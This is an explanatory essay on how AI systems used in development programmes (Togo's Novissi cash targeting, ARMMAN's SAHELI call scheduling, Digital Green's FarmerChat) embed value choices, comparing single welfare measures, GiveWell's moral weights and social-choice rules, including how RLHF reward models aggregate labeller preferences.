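# Whose values should an AI system for global development serve when communities disagree?

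## What the system decides and where values enter

An AI system for development is software that uses machine learning or a language model to target, allocate or advise in anti-poverty, health, farming or education programmes. Governments and charities run such systems in low- and middle-income countries, usually because resources such as cash, health workers' time or farm advisers are scarce. Each system has an objective, which is the quantity its builders set it up to maximise. Somebody has to choose that quantity, and the programme's intended beneficiaries, or recipients, do not all want the same thing.

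### Three systems

Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched the emergency cash programme Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language) in April 2020, when Covid lockdowns stopped much of the country's informal work. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one, so it used machine learning for the programme's rural phase. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The researchers used satellite images to estimate the wealth of each 2.4-kilometre square of the country, then averaged the estimates for each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit. The government selected the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons. The researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in those areas and scored each one with a proxy means test, a formula that estimates how poor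 a household is from visible traits such as housing and assets. They trained a model to predict that score from phone records. The model could rank every subscriber who had used a phone recently, and the money went to registrants it ranked among the poorest. *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, by J-PAL, a network of economists who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that 138,500 people were paid this way.

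Novissi has ended. Its successor, ASTRE, has 80,000 direct beneficiaries in 2026 and will have almost nine times the budget in 2027, according to allAfrica's *Togo* (2026). ASTRE is meant to find poor households through a unique ID and a social registry, both of which Togo lacked in 2020. GiveDirectly, the charity that paid for Novissi's rural transfers, has launched five more studies of the phone method in Bangladesh, Malawi, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a 2025 pilot in the Malawian city of Mzuzu reached 12,800 households.

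ARMMAN, a non-profit in Mumbai, India, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about their health, and about 22% of them drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can bring a woman back, but staff had time for only about 225 targeted calls a week in the first field study, which included 23,003 women (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021, *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*). SAHELI, a system that ARMMAN developed with Google researchers, chose whom to call. For each woman, it estimated the probability that she would listen next week, depending on whether she listened this week and whether she got a call. It used these estimates to compute a priority score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest bonus for *not* calling her that would leave a planner indifferent between calling and not calling. A woman scores low if she would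 listen without a call or if a call would not change whether she listens.

*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAHELI went live in April 2022 and reached more than 350,000 mothers before the project closed in summer 2025. ARMMAN's current AI work leans towards chatbots. Its *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) for January to March lists over 6,500 users of a chatbot for mothers, while another chatbot answers health workers' questions about high-risk pregnancies in 30 of the 33 districts of Telangana state. ARMMAN is still working on allocation, too. *Making every call count*, by Tambe and Taneja, describes a newer model that picks the time of day for each woman's automated call. ARMMAN has piloted it with about 17,500 women in the state of Odisha.

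FarmerChat is a growing advice system from the non-profit Digital Green. A farmer types or speaks a question about pests, livestock or the weather, and a language model writes an answer. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reports over 1 million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil in February 2026. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* reports more than 1 million in India alone.

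### The objective, written out

SAHELI's objective gives one point for each woman who listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds in a given week, and nothing for anyone else. Novissi's rural phase directed money to people with the lowest predicted wealth. FarmerChat's objective is harder to identify. OpenAI's *Digital Green* describes the purpose as raising farmers' income. In *Farmer.Chat*, Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) present the tool as a remedy for poor access to advice, which hurts productivity and sustainability. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, lists targets of 5.5 million users by April 2028 and a cost of under a dollar per user. A chatbot tuned for one of these goals might not do well on the others.

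Most such objectives, whether or not anybody has written them down, are versions of one formula:

W = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Σₖ vₖ xᵢₖ)

W is the total score of an option, and the system picks the option with the highest W. The letter i stands for a person and k for a kind of outcome, such as health or income. The term xᵢₖ is how much person i gains in outcome k. The outcome weight vₖ sets how much one kind of gain counts relative to another. The welfare weight wᵢ sets how much a given gain counts depending on who receives it. The sign Σ means adding up, first over each person's outcomes and then over all the people.

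Suppose one option spares a herder a week of illness and the other brings a widow $20. If a week of illness counts as much as $30 and both people have a welfare weight of 1, the herder's option wins by 30 to 20. With the same facts, the widow's option wins by 40 to 30 if her weight is 2, or by 20 to 15 if both weights stay at 1 but a week of illness counts as much as only $15.

The formula involves four value choices, the first of which is which outcomes to include. SAHELI counted listening, which matters only if it leads to something else. Verma and colleagues checked whether it did with a survey three months after the expected delivery date. Women whom the system had picked for calls did somewhat better than similar women who got none. Their average score for still taking calcium was 0.31 against 0.24, and for iron it was 0.28 against 0.23, though the iron difference was not statistically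 significant at the usual 5% level. Listening was therefore a tolerable proxy for at least some health behaviour, but nobody knew that when the system went live.

Surveys after the Novissi programme found gains in food security, mental health and perceived economic standing, but *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) did not find similar results when estimating the effects from phone data. Later work that J-PAL summarises found that call and text records track lasting wealth better than they track hunger or distress. A builder who has only phone records will be tempted to leave hunger and distress out of the formula simply because they are hard to measure.

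Values also enter through how a system trades one outcome against another. SAHELI and Novissi each had a single outcome, which amounts to giving every other outcome a weight of zero. A system that advises people has to weigh several. If a farmer asks which maize to plant, and one variety yields more in a good year while another survives drought, any recommendation implies how much income is worth giving up for safety, even if no programmer specified an amount.

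These programs differ in whose gains count more. In its first phase, Novissi paid eligible women 12,250 CFA francs a month (about $22.50) and eligible men 10,500. ASTRE keeps a similar preference. The World Bank (2023), which finances it, describes incentives for households to name a woman as the recipient. SAHELI treated all enrolled women alike, so calls went to those whose listening would increase most, whether or not they were among the poorest. But such a calculation leaves out anyone without a phone. In rural Togo, a pre-pandemic survey found that 71% of men and 33% of women owned one. ARMMAN has set up pilots for women without phones, in which groups gather in a village home to hear recorded messages. A score based on weekly phone listening would not include these sessions, though the preceding issue of ARMMAN's *Quarterly Impact Report* (2026) counts 1,669 women who listened offline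 in the last three months of 2025.

The remaining choice is how much inequality matters. The weight now depends on how little a person has, whatever group they belong to. A common rule sets wᵢ = (1/cᵢ)^η, where cᵢ is the person's consumption and η (eta) is the degree of inequality aversion, or how strongly the objective favours gains to the worse off. At η = 0, an extra dollar counts the same whoever receives it. At η = 1, a person who lives on half as much as another gets twice the weight, and at η = 2, four times the weight.

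Aiken and colleagues used a smooth version of this rule to score ways of dividing $4 million among 154,238 registrants. Every targeting method they compared could score higher than an equal payment to everyone, as long as it paid a sensible share of people. This result requires an η above zero. If η is zero, every division of the $4 million gives the same total, so finding the poor does not raise the score. The case for targeting the poor at all therefore depends on a value judgement, one that most people share.

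### What better data cannot settle

Better data improve the estimates of xᵢₖ, the gains. They leave vₖ and wᵢ where they were.

In the first phase of Togo's Novissi program, the government paid informal workers around the capital, reasoning that the lockdown had hit them hardest. Aiken and colleagues later tested how well that occupation rule would find the poorest 29% of people in the rural cantons, the share that the rural budget could cover. The rule missed 78% of them, compared with 70% for a random draw and 53% for the phone model. But the rule was designed to reach people who had just lost their pay, not to find the poorest. Even perfect predictors of poverty and lost income would produce two different lists of names, and no further data would show which list to pay.

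Better engineering has the same limit. The early version of SAHELI trained its model to predict women's behaviour as accurately as possible, while a later version trained it directly on the listening that its calls would produce. In a trial with 3,000 women in each group, the later version prevented 560 drops in engagement, about three times as many as the earlier version's 181, but the target was still 30 seconds of listening.

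A system can learn the weights partly from people. Researchers can ask people how they would trade health against income, and the research organisation IDinsight has done so for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that uses the answers in its funding decisions. But people's answers conflict, and somebody still has to make value choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers.

People can disagree about facts, about values within a community, or about values between communities. A community here is a group that shares a place or way of life and that a programme treats as a unit. Two health officials may both want fewer anaemic mothers but disagree about whether phone messages get anyone to take iron pills, which is a factual dispute that a trial can settle. Two women in one village may agree on every fact, yet one would rather have water for her field and the other a nurse nearby. Values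 differ between communities when, for example, most people in one district put health first and most people in the next put income first. A single "community preference" can reflect that difference between districts while hiding the one between the two women. Real complaints also mix these kinds of disagreement. A man who votes against a clinic may value health as much as anyone but expect that the nurse will never turn up.

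### Whose values might count

In *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology*, Wein (2026) complains that governments are drafting AI strategies with little input from citizens, and writes, "Someone must decide what to prioritise for whom." Many groups could claim that role. Recipients have the most obvious claim, since they live with the result. Their neighbours who get nothing also have a stake, and they were the majority in Novissi's rural phase, which covered fewer than a third of the people in the chosen cantons. Local leaders, who often act as intermediaries between programmes and villages, helped to publicise Novissi, and in other programmes they have a say in which households receive aid.

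Governments have legal authority and a view of the whole country. Togo's government set two goals for the rural phase, to reach the poorest places and then the poorest people in them. It chose 100 cantons as a compromise between reaching the poorest villages and avoiding too much concentration in particular regions. Funders attach conditions, as the World Bank did with its incentives for naming women. Developers turn these goals and conditions into code. ARMMAN supplied the 30-second threshold for counting a listener as engaged, and the researchers used it as the reward. FarmerChat also depends on a second developer, OpenAI, because Digital Green builds on its models, which come with their own tendencies.

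The ways of choosing among all these people's values can be compared with an invented example. A government has one budget for two districts, North and South, and can fund only one of three programmes. The numbers are each district's gain, in points on a common scale.

| Programme | Gain to North | Gain to South |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 9 | 2 |
| Cash grants | 4 | 4 |
| Irrigation | 7 | 3 |

Which programme should win?

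One answer is to apply a single measure of welfare to everyone and fund whatever scores highest on it. Another is to ask everyone affected what they prefer and combine their preferences by a fixed rule. A third is to let each community set its own goal, even if North and South end up with different ones. The fourth is to guarantee every person a minimum level of health or income, for instance, that no welfare measure, vote or local choice may override.

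## The case for one measure of welfare for everyone

The clinic ranks highest on a single measure of welfare. It brings the two districts a total of 11 points, compared with 10 for irrigation and 8 for cash grants. North gets 9 of the 11 points, which people in South may well resent. Defenders of a single measure would reply that patients in both districts count equally, and that the clinic happens to do more good in North.

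That reply rests on impartiality. A week of malaria is as bad for a child in one district as for a child in the other. If two people would gain equally, there is no reason to favour either, so whoever decides should add up everyone's gains and choose the option with the largest total. In the formula for W, the outcome weights vₖ are then the same everywhere, and every person's welfare weight wᵢ is 1 once gains are measured in units of welfare.

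A common measure also lets a funder get more out of a fixed budget. Suppose the last programme that a health ministry funds in one province costs $100 per year of healthy life, and the last one in another province costs $50. Moving $1,000 from the first province to the second loses 10 healthy years and gains 20. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, gives this kind of reason for holding very different programmes to one "bar" of benefit per dollar. The ministry cannot spot such a gap if one province counts vaccinations and the other counts visits from nurses. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that a planner cannot compare hepatitis treatment with a measles vaccine by counting cases of liver failure and cases of measles.

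Defenders of a single set of numbers also count it as an advantage that critics can easily challenge the numbers and see how much the results depend on them. GiveWell publishes its numbers and offers donors a tool for entering their own and seeing how its top charities' scores change. GiveWell (2025) calculates the effect of doubling the value it places on consumption. A programme that raises incomes and now rates 6 times as good as cash transfers would rate 12. A life-saving programme that now rates 10 would also rate 12, because programmes that protect young children tend to raise their later earnings too.

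### Three units

Economists often measure material welfare by the logarithm of consumption, meaning the goods and services a person uses in a year. If welfare is ln(c), doubling consumption adds ln(2c) − ln(c) = ln 2, or about 0.69, at any starting level. Going from $300 a year to $600 therefore counts as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. The $50,000 needed to double one rich person's consumption could double the consumption of about 167 people who live on $300. An impartial measure can thus favour the poor simply because a dollar adds more to their welfare. Applied to consumption in dollars, this measure is the rule with inequality aversion η = 1.

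Log consumption leaves out whatever money does not buy. It barely reflects an illness that costs a family nothing, or a wife's lack of any say over the household's money. It also includes no value for a death, so anyone comparing cash with medicine has to take that value from another source.

The usual unit for health is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) set out the method. An analyst multiplies the years people live in poor health by a severity weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then adds the years people lose by dying early. Dying 10 years early counts as 10 DALYs, and living for 10 years with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as 2. A programme's score is the number of DALYs it prevents.

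The DALY is designed to be impartial. *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, a World Health Organization page, explains that everyone in the same state of health gets the same severity weight, regardless of race, occupation or social class. Turner and colleagues contrast the DALY with the quality-adjusted life year, a similar measure that is more common in rich countries and typically takes its weights from the local population. DALYs forgo local weights so that countries stay comparable. They also ignore income, and GiveWell (2020) notes that they give no weight to stillbirths, a family's grief or the general benefits of having contraception available.

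Life-satisfaction years, or WELLBYs, are measured by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* defines one WELLBY as one point on a ten-point scale for one person for one year. Someone whose answer rises from 4 to 6 and stays there for three years gains 6 WELLBYs. The measure is attractive because respondents decide for themselves how important money, health, family and faith are. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that favours this unit, has shown that it can be used to value both doubled consumption and a child's life. GiveWell has also used it to estimate that $1,000 buys 17 WELLBYs through StrongMinds, a charity that provides psychotherapy, and 70 through mosquito nets.

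WELLBYs miss anything a person cares about that does not change their life-satisfaction score. They also require an assumption, which the scale does not provide, about which score is no better than being dead. If that score is 0, a year of life at 4 is worth 4 WELLBYs. If it is 2, the same year is worth 2, and every life-saving programme is worth half as much for people at 4.

Impartiality does not settle every question within these units either. Open Philanthropy reports that a Kenyan child who dies of malaria loses 68 years of life according to Kenyan life tables. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY figures, applies one ideal lifespan to the whole world and puts the loss at 84 years or more. Under the larger figure, a death in Kenya counts the same as a death in Japan, but the smaller figure better predicts how many years a programme would add. Open Philanthropy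 saw a moral case for the uniform figure but leaned towards lower numbers because it wanted to estimate actual effects.

Using one measure is harder when a funder puts income and survival on the same scale. If higher income makes life better, a year of a rich person's life contains more welfare than a year of a poor person's, so extending the rich person's life should count for more. Open Philanthropy called this "a deeply concerning line of reasoning" and pointed out that it rarely matters in practice, since extending a poor person's life costs so much less. DALYs avoid the problem by counting every healthy year equally. Still, "everyone counts the same" can mean that all lives count equally or that all units of welfare do, so people who agree with the phrase may disagree about how to add up the benefits.

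### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million to programmes in 32 countries in its 2025 accounting year. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts Coefficient Giving's commitments at $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028. GiveWell ranks programmes with moral weights (the vₖ of the formula), which are numerical values for different outcomes on a scale where doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. GiveWell's researchers, rather than an AI system, apply these weights, but an AI system that divided aid between health and income would need the same kind of numbers.

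In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave value judgements to donors and to look for the best programmes under several definitions of value. By 2017 it was asking its staff for their own weights, and for several years it used the median of the resulting estimates. Some staff considered life expectancy or grief, and others consulted philosophers or government practice. In early 2019 this method valued a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. The results could change sharply when staff joined or left, and the staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help.

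Later that year GiveWell raised both numbers to 100, partly because poor people in a survey it had funded in Ghana and Kenya valued saving lives, especially young children's, more highly than its staff did. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare deaths at different ages. The current age curve gives 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to years of life lost and 10% to the views of one staff member who had been near the median. It rises from 84 for a newborn to 134 for a child of five to nine, then falls to 12 for people over 80. Preventing a year of disability as bad as death counts as 2.3.

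GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) gives very rough figures for what $10,000 could do: double consumption for 15 very poor people for a year through cash transfers, correct clubfoot in eight children, or prevent two child deaths from malaria. GiveWell's weights are 30 for a lifetime with clubfoot and 127 for the death of a child aged one to four, so the totals are 15 for cash, 240 for clubfoot and 254 for malaria. Counting the benefits to recipients' neighbours would raise the total for cash, but cash would still come last even if the weights were imprecise. A slightly higher weight for disability, however, would put clubfoot ahead of malaria.

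GiveWell does not argue separately for using one set of moral weights in all 32 countries, but its need to compare grants across borders supplies a reason. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) includes separate survey estimates that work out at about 700 doublings of consumption for a life in Ghana and 50 in Kenya. A funder who took these literally, and counted a doubling the same in both countries, would prevent one death in Ghana rather than 13 in Kenya. If the funder instead valued lives equally, a doubling in Kenya would count for 14 times as much as one in Ghana. The estimates are far too imprecise for either use, but exact ones would create the same difficulty, because anyone who moves money between countries has to hold something constant, such as the value of a life or of a doubling.

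### Eighty doublings or one death

Suppose two programmes cost the same. One prevents a death, and the other gives out cash that doubles consumption for 80 people for a year. If each doubling counts as 1, the cash programme scores 80, so the choice depends on whether preventing a death counts for more than 80 doublings.

| GiveWell's weights | Value of preventing the death | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
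| Early 2019, child | 48 | Cash |
| Early 2019, adult | 85 | Life-saving |
| Late 2019, child or adult | 100 | Life-saving |
| Current, newborn | 84 | Life-saving |
| Current, five-year-old | 134 | Life-saving |
| Current, person over 80 | 12 | Cash |

For a child's death, the answer reversed during 2019, although neither programme had changed. Most real decisions are less sensitive to the choice of weights. GiveWell tested other plausible weights that year and found that they would not have changed its planned grants much.

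GiveWell has since loosened its rule. In a June 2025 podcast, its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, said that the weights were "very much not true in an objective sense", and a colleague announced a lower threshold for programmes that raise incomes. The new threshold suits a donor who values consumption twice as much as GiveWell does. For that donor, the 80 doublings are worth 160, which is more than even the five-year-old's 134. By contrast, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does.

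The two thresholds are awkward for a strict believer in one measure, because the fixed-budget argument applies to them as much as to the ministry with two provinces. The defence is that nobody knows the right weights, so it is reasonable to spread the money over more than one plausible set. The Happier Lives Institute had pressed Open Philanthropy on similar grounds to adopt several worldviews within its global health work. This is a sensible response to doubt, but it means using several measures for now instead of one.

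### Whose outlook the unit reflects

Critics say, with good evidence, that a supposedly universal unit reflects the outlook of the people who built it. Murray acknowledged four "social choices" in the DALY, and Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, finds at least eight. One early version gave the most weight to a year of healthy life at age 25, on the grounds that people of some ages do more to make society flourish. In 2008, blindness had a severity weight of 0.6 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. GiveWell's age curve comes mainly from 70 large donors, and GiveWell itself says that the donors had limited knowledge of recipients' lives and were not very diverse in race, gender, income or country.

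Defenders of a single measure can point out that its weights are revised when people object. The Global Burden of Disease study has dropped its age weights, and it now takes its severity weights from surveys of the general public instead of panels of experts. GiveWell doubled its weight for a young child's life after a survey of people in Ghana and Kenya. This is a decent but partial reply, because GiveWell still decided for itself how much the survey should count. The survey's two methods had put the weight at 143 and 318, and GiveWell, which had reasons to distrust the answers, chose 100.

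So the objection is a sound argument against the way organisations have set the unit, but not against having one, since a broader group of people could set it. Whether people in different cultures would mean the same thing by their answers is a separate, empirical question.

### Goods that count as zero

Another objection is that a formula gives no value to whatever its builders left out. For example, the cheapest route for a canal might cross a burial ground. A planning system using such a formula would count the extra harvests as income but give no value to the graves, the families' tie to the land or the duty they feel to their dead. It would also leave out dignity and kinship.

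A measure of welfare can misstate even the goods it is meant to cover, because it leaves things out. *Asymmetries of Poverty* (2008) argues that DALYs understate the burden of neglected tropical diseases, which are chronic infections common among disadvantaged people in poor countries. GiveWell admits that its weights have gaps too. Their three main outcomes are deaths, ill health and consumption, but surgery for fistula, a childbirth injury, may spare a woman stigma as well as disability, and contraception may give her more control over her life.

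Supporters of a single measure can reply that it should be expanded to include what it leaves out. GiveWell plans to look for ways to do this, and life satisfaction may already capture some of what is missing, since a family that loses its graves will probably report being less satisfied. This approach works for goods that people would trade at some rate, but less well for those they refuse to trade at all. In a recent Kenyan study, IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers could outweigh one more child's life. Any finite weight on a child's life would misrepresent their view, and an infinite weight would commit the whole budget to saving children's lives.

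Automation makes omissions from a welfare measure more dangerous. An engineer who compares three canal routes by hand may never come across one that gains a little income by cutting through every shrine in the valley. Software that scores 10,000 routes will find it, and will choose it even if it scores only 101 against 100 for the next best. Harder optimisation tends to turn up more options like this, which raise the measure but harm something it leaves out. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

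This objection applies to any fixed goal, since locally chosen objectives also leave things out, and a broad measure at least leaves out less. A better protection is to let people overrule the score. Open Philanthropy was not confident that its estimates were right even to within a factor of two, and it said it would keep giving considerable weight to factors outside them. A funder with that attitude would treat scores of 101 and 100 as a tie. A system that simply picks the option with the highest W would choose the 101 unless someone designed it to allow for that uncertainty. But when officials can overrule the score, their own unstated values again influence the decision, and the measure was supposed to bring those values into the open.

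### Refusing to compare

People who would rather not put numbers on lives and harvests still have to trade one off against the other, and without a common measure that trade-off is harder to see. GiveWell wrote in a 2020 document that anyone who gives to one charity over another "is implicitly using moral weights", and IDinsight says the same of every policymaker with a limited budget.

Choosing between programmes without a common scale can also waste money. Suppose a ministry with no fixed weights for comparing benefits funds a programme that prevents one death over one that doubles consumption for 80 people. The next year, at the same cost, it can prevent one death or double consumption for 60 people, and it chooses the second. Over the two years, it has prevented one death and doubled consumption for 60 people. With the opposite choices, it would have prevented one death and doubled consumption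 for 80. Whatever a life is worth, the ministry could have helped 20 more people for the same money, and without a common scale it is unlikely to notice.

This argument for consistency is strong within one budget and one set of values, but weaker when the values belong to different people. North might make the first choice because its people value a life at more than 80 doublings, and South might make the second because its people value a life at fewer than 60. A planner who swapped the two decisions would still gain 20 doublings, but would leave each district with the programme it had turned down.

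## The case for combining the preferences of everyone affected

A planner who combines everyone's preferences by a fixed rule does not have to decide what is good for North or South. Economists call this method aggregation, and social choice theory is the study of such rules.

Combining everyone's preferences does not require an outsider's theory of what is good. The families whose graves lie on the canal route can rank that route last without explaining why. This approach also counts everyone. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that everyone affected by an AI system should have a say in it, which may mean the general public. They object that a few decision-makers usually determine how a system works, and they include its training objective among the choices that people should make together. The rule for combining preferences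 is also as public as GiveWell's weights, so a district that loses can redo the arithmetic and argue for a different rule.

Combining people's preferences depends on getting their honest and considered answers, which surveys do not always produce. Even with perfect answers, someone has to choose the rule for combining them.

### Sum, product or minimum

Suppose the numbers in the two-district table show how strongly each district's residents want each programme. A family of formulas called generalised means can combine them:

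M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores that n people or groups give an option, and p is a number no greater than 1 that the planner chooses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, so it ranks options by their total scores. Lower values of p give more influence to the lowest scores. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the nth root of the product of the scores, and as p approaches minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The formula applies inequality aversion, with η = 1 − p, to people's scores instead of their consumption.

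Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, note that generalised means are the only rules that meet several standard conditions at once. For example, raising one person's score never lowers the result, and swapping two people's names doesn't change it. But these conditions don't determine the exponent p, and the choice of p alone can decide which programme ranks first.

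| Programme | North | South | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 2 |
| Cash grants | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Irrigation | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |

The clinic ranks first by the sum, irrigation by the product and cash by the minimum. The clinic ranks first when p is above about 0.4, irrigation when p is between about −1.6 and 0.4, and cash when p is below about −1.6.

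Now suppose South's residents had used a scale four times as long. They would want the same things, in the same order and with the same relative strength, but all their scores would be four times as high. Or suppose their scale had started at 10 instead of 0.

| South's scores | Winner on the sum | Winner on the product | Winner on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | Clinic (11) | Irrigation (21) | Cash (4) |
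| Multiplied by 4 | Cash (20) | Irrigation (84) | Clinic (8) |
| Raised by 10 | Clinic (21) | Clinic (108) | Clinic (9) |

Each rule relies on a different comparison between people. The sum requires a point in North to be worth as much as a point in South, but either scale can start anywhere. The product does not require a common unit, which is why irrigation remains the choice after the multiplication by 4, but it does require a meaningful zero for each district. The minimum requires levels to be comparable, since it depends on who is worst off.

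The claim that aggregation imposes no outside theory is only partly true. Treating North's 9 and South's 9 as equal requires much the same judgement as building a welfare measure. Multiplying the scores requires the least judgement of this kind, because "no programme at all" is a natural zero for both districts. But an option that brings anyone no benefit then scores zero overall, so one indifferent village could block a programme that every other village badly wants.

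Another option is to rescale the scores so that each district's favourite programme gets the same score, say 10. Irrigation then has the highest sum, product and minimum. But this assumes that the two districts have the same amount at stake. If the original scores were right, North stood to gain 9 points from its favourite and South only 4.

### What rankings can and cannot do

A planner could try to avoid such comparisons by asking only for rankings, but North and South rank the three programmes in exactly opposite orders, so the result is a tie. More voters would usually break the tie but would create a different problem.

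Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, every rule for combining people's rankings breaks at least one of five reasonable conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people hold. It must produce a consistent group ranking, so that if the clinic beats irrigation and irrigation beats cash, the clinic beats cash. If everyone prefers the clinic to cash, the group ranking must agree. The group's order of any two options may depend only on how people order those two. Finally, no single person may get their way every time.

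Majority voting can produce inconsistent group preferences. Suppose one village ranks the clinic first, then irrigation, then cash. A second village ranks irrigation first, then cash, then the clinic, and a third ranks cash first, then the clinic, then irrigation. Two of the three villages prefer the clinic to irrigation, two prefer irrigation to cash, and two prefer cash to the clinic. A majority would therefore prefer a different programme whichever one the planner funds.

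The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, always gives a consistent ranking but breaks a different condition, because its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is on the ballot. With three options, it gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose three villages rank the clinic first, cash second and irrigation last, while two villages rank cash first, irrigation second and the clinic last. Cash wins with 7 points, against 6 for the clinic and 2 for irrigation. If the ministry drops irrigation, which came last, the clinic beats cash by three villages to two. An official who wanted cash to win would therefore have a reason to keep irrigation on the ballot.

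Aggregation is still possible despite Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Adding up scores that are comparable between people meets all the theorem's other conditions. A planner therefore has to compare strength of feeling between people or accept a rule that violates one of those conditions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the theorem does not carry over directly to AI training, which uses continuous scores, but that there is still no neutral way to combine conflicting preferences.

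### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to prefer adding people's utilities to the alternatives. He assumed that each person, and a planner acting for society, judges risky prospects by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumed that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone else is. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the planner's ranking must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This rules out ranking prospects by the product of people's utilities or by the lowest one.

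This is a strong conclusion from mild-looking premises, but it doesn't specify the weights, so North and South can still argue over how much each of them counts. Critics have also rejected the premise that society should evaluate risks as one person would. If two equally sick patients need the only hospital bed, tossing a coin is no better on an equally weighted sum than giving the bed to the first patient, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection in 1967.

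A further assumption, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, matters more for development work. Suppose a proposed river gate would help North in a wet year and South in a dry one. The district it helps gains 10, and the other loses 12. North's residents are 80% sure that the year will be wet, and South's are 80% sure that it will be dry. Each district expects a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so both vote for the gate. But the total will be 10 − 12 = −2 either way, so a planner who weights the districts equally has to reject a project that both districts want.

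The same clash arises with other numbers. Economists have since proved that when people's beliefs and values differ enough, a planner can always respect unanimous preferences only by adopting one person's beliefs and giving that person all the weight.

An AI system should collect people's values separately from their forecasts. A villager who votes against a clinic because he expects the nurse never to turn up should be able to say how much he would value a clinic with a nurse. Attendance records can then be used to estimate how likely she is to turn up. But a ministry that replaces villagers' forecasts with its own can convince itself that any project is worthwhile, and the villagers may know more about absent nurses than the ministry does. Using records that both sides can inspect is a reasonable safeguard.

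### The vote inside a chatbot's training

Advice systems such as FarmerChat run on language models that already combine many people's preferences, though few people describe this as voting. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers see two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often labellers prefer one to the other. The developer then adjusts the language model to give high-scoring answers more often. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot in the loss function" (the formula whose value training reduces).

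Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the voting rule in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the reward model has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their Borda scores, meaning the chance that a random labeller prefers an answer to a random alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. The method has the same weakness as the five-village example, because adding near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the others, and language models produce near-copies all the time.

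Training an AI system on people's preferences can nearly eliminate the answer a minority prefers. For example, farmers might ask which maize to plant. Of 100 labellers, 70 prefer the answer that recommends a high-yield variety and 30 prefer the one that recommends a drought-tolerant variety. The reward model's scores for the two answers then differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Training multiplies the AI system's probability of giving each answer by e^(β × score), where β controls how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the system was equally likely to give either answer before training and β is 1, it recommends the drought-tolerant maize 30% of the time. With the same labeller preferences and a β of 5, the odds against that answer become (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so it appears about 1.4% of the time.

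Many developers go further and replace the labels on each comparison with the majority's choice before training, which removes the 30 dissenters' labels from the data. Halpern and colleagues show that this changes the method from the Borda count to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

The labels also don't show how much people care. The 30 labellers may be thinking of farms where a dry year means hunger, and the other 70 of a few extra sacks of grain. With one comparison per labeller, a population with no preference either way produces the same data as one split evenly between strong opposing views. A developer could not use such data to calculate the product or the minimum. At least in theory, this is easy to fix, because two comparisons per person would be enough under fairly mild assumptions.

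Real reward models cannot score each answer independently, because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this type can rank answer B above answer A even when every labeller prefers A. Such unanimity is rare in practice, but any ordinary voting rule would rank A above B when it occurs.

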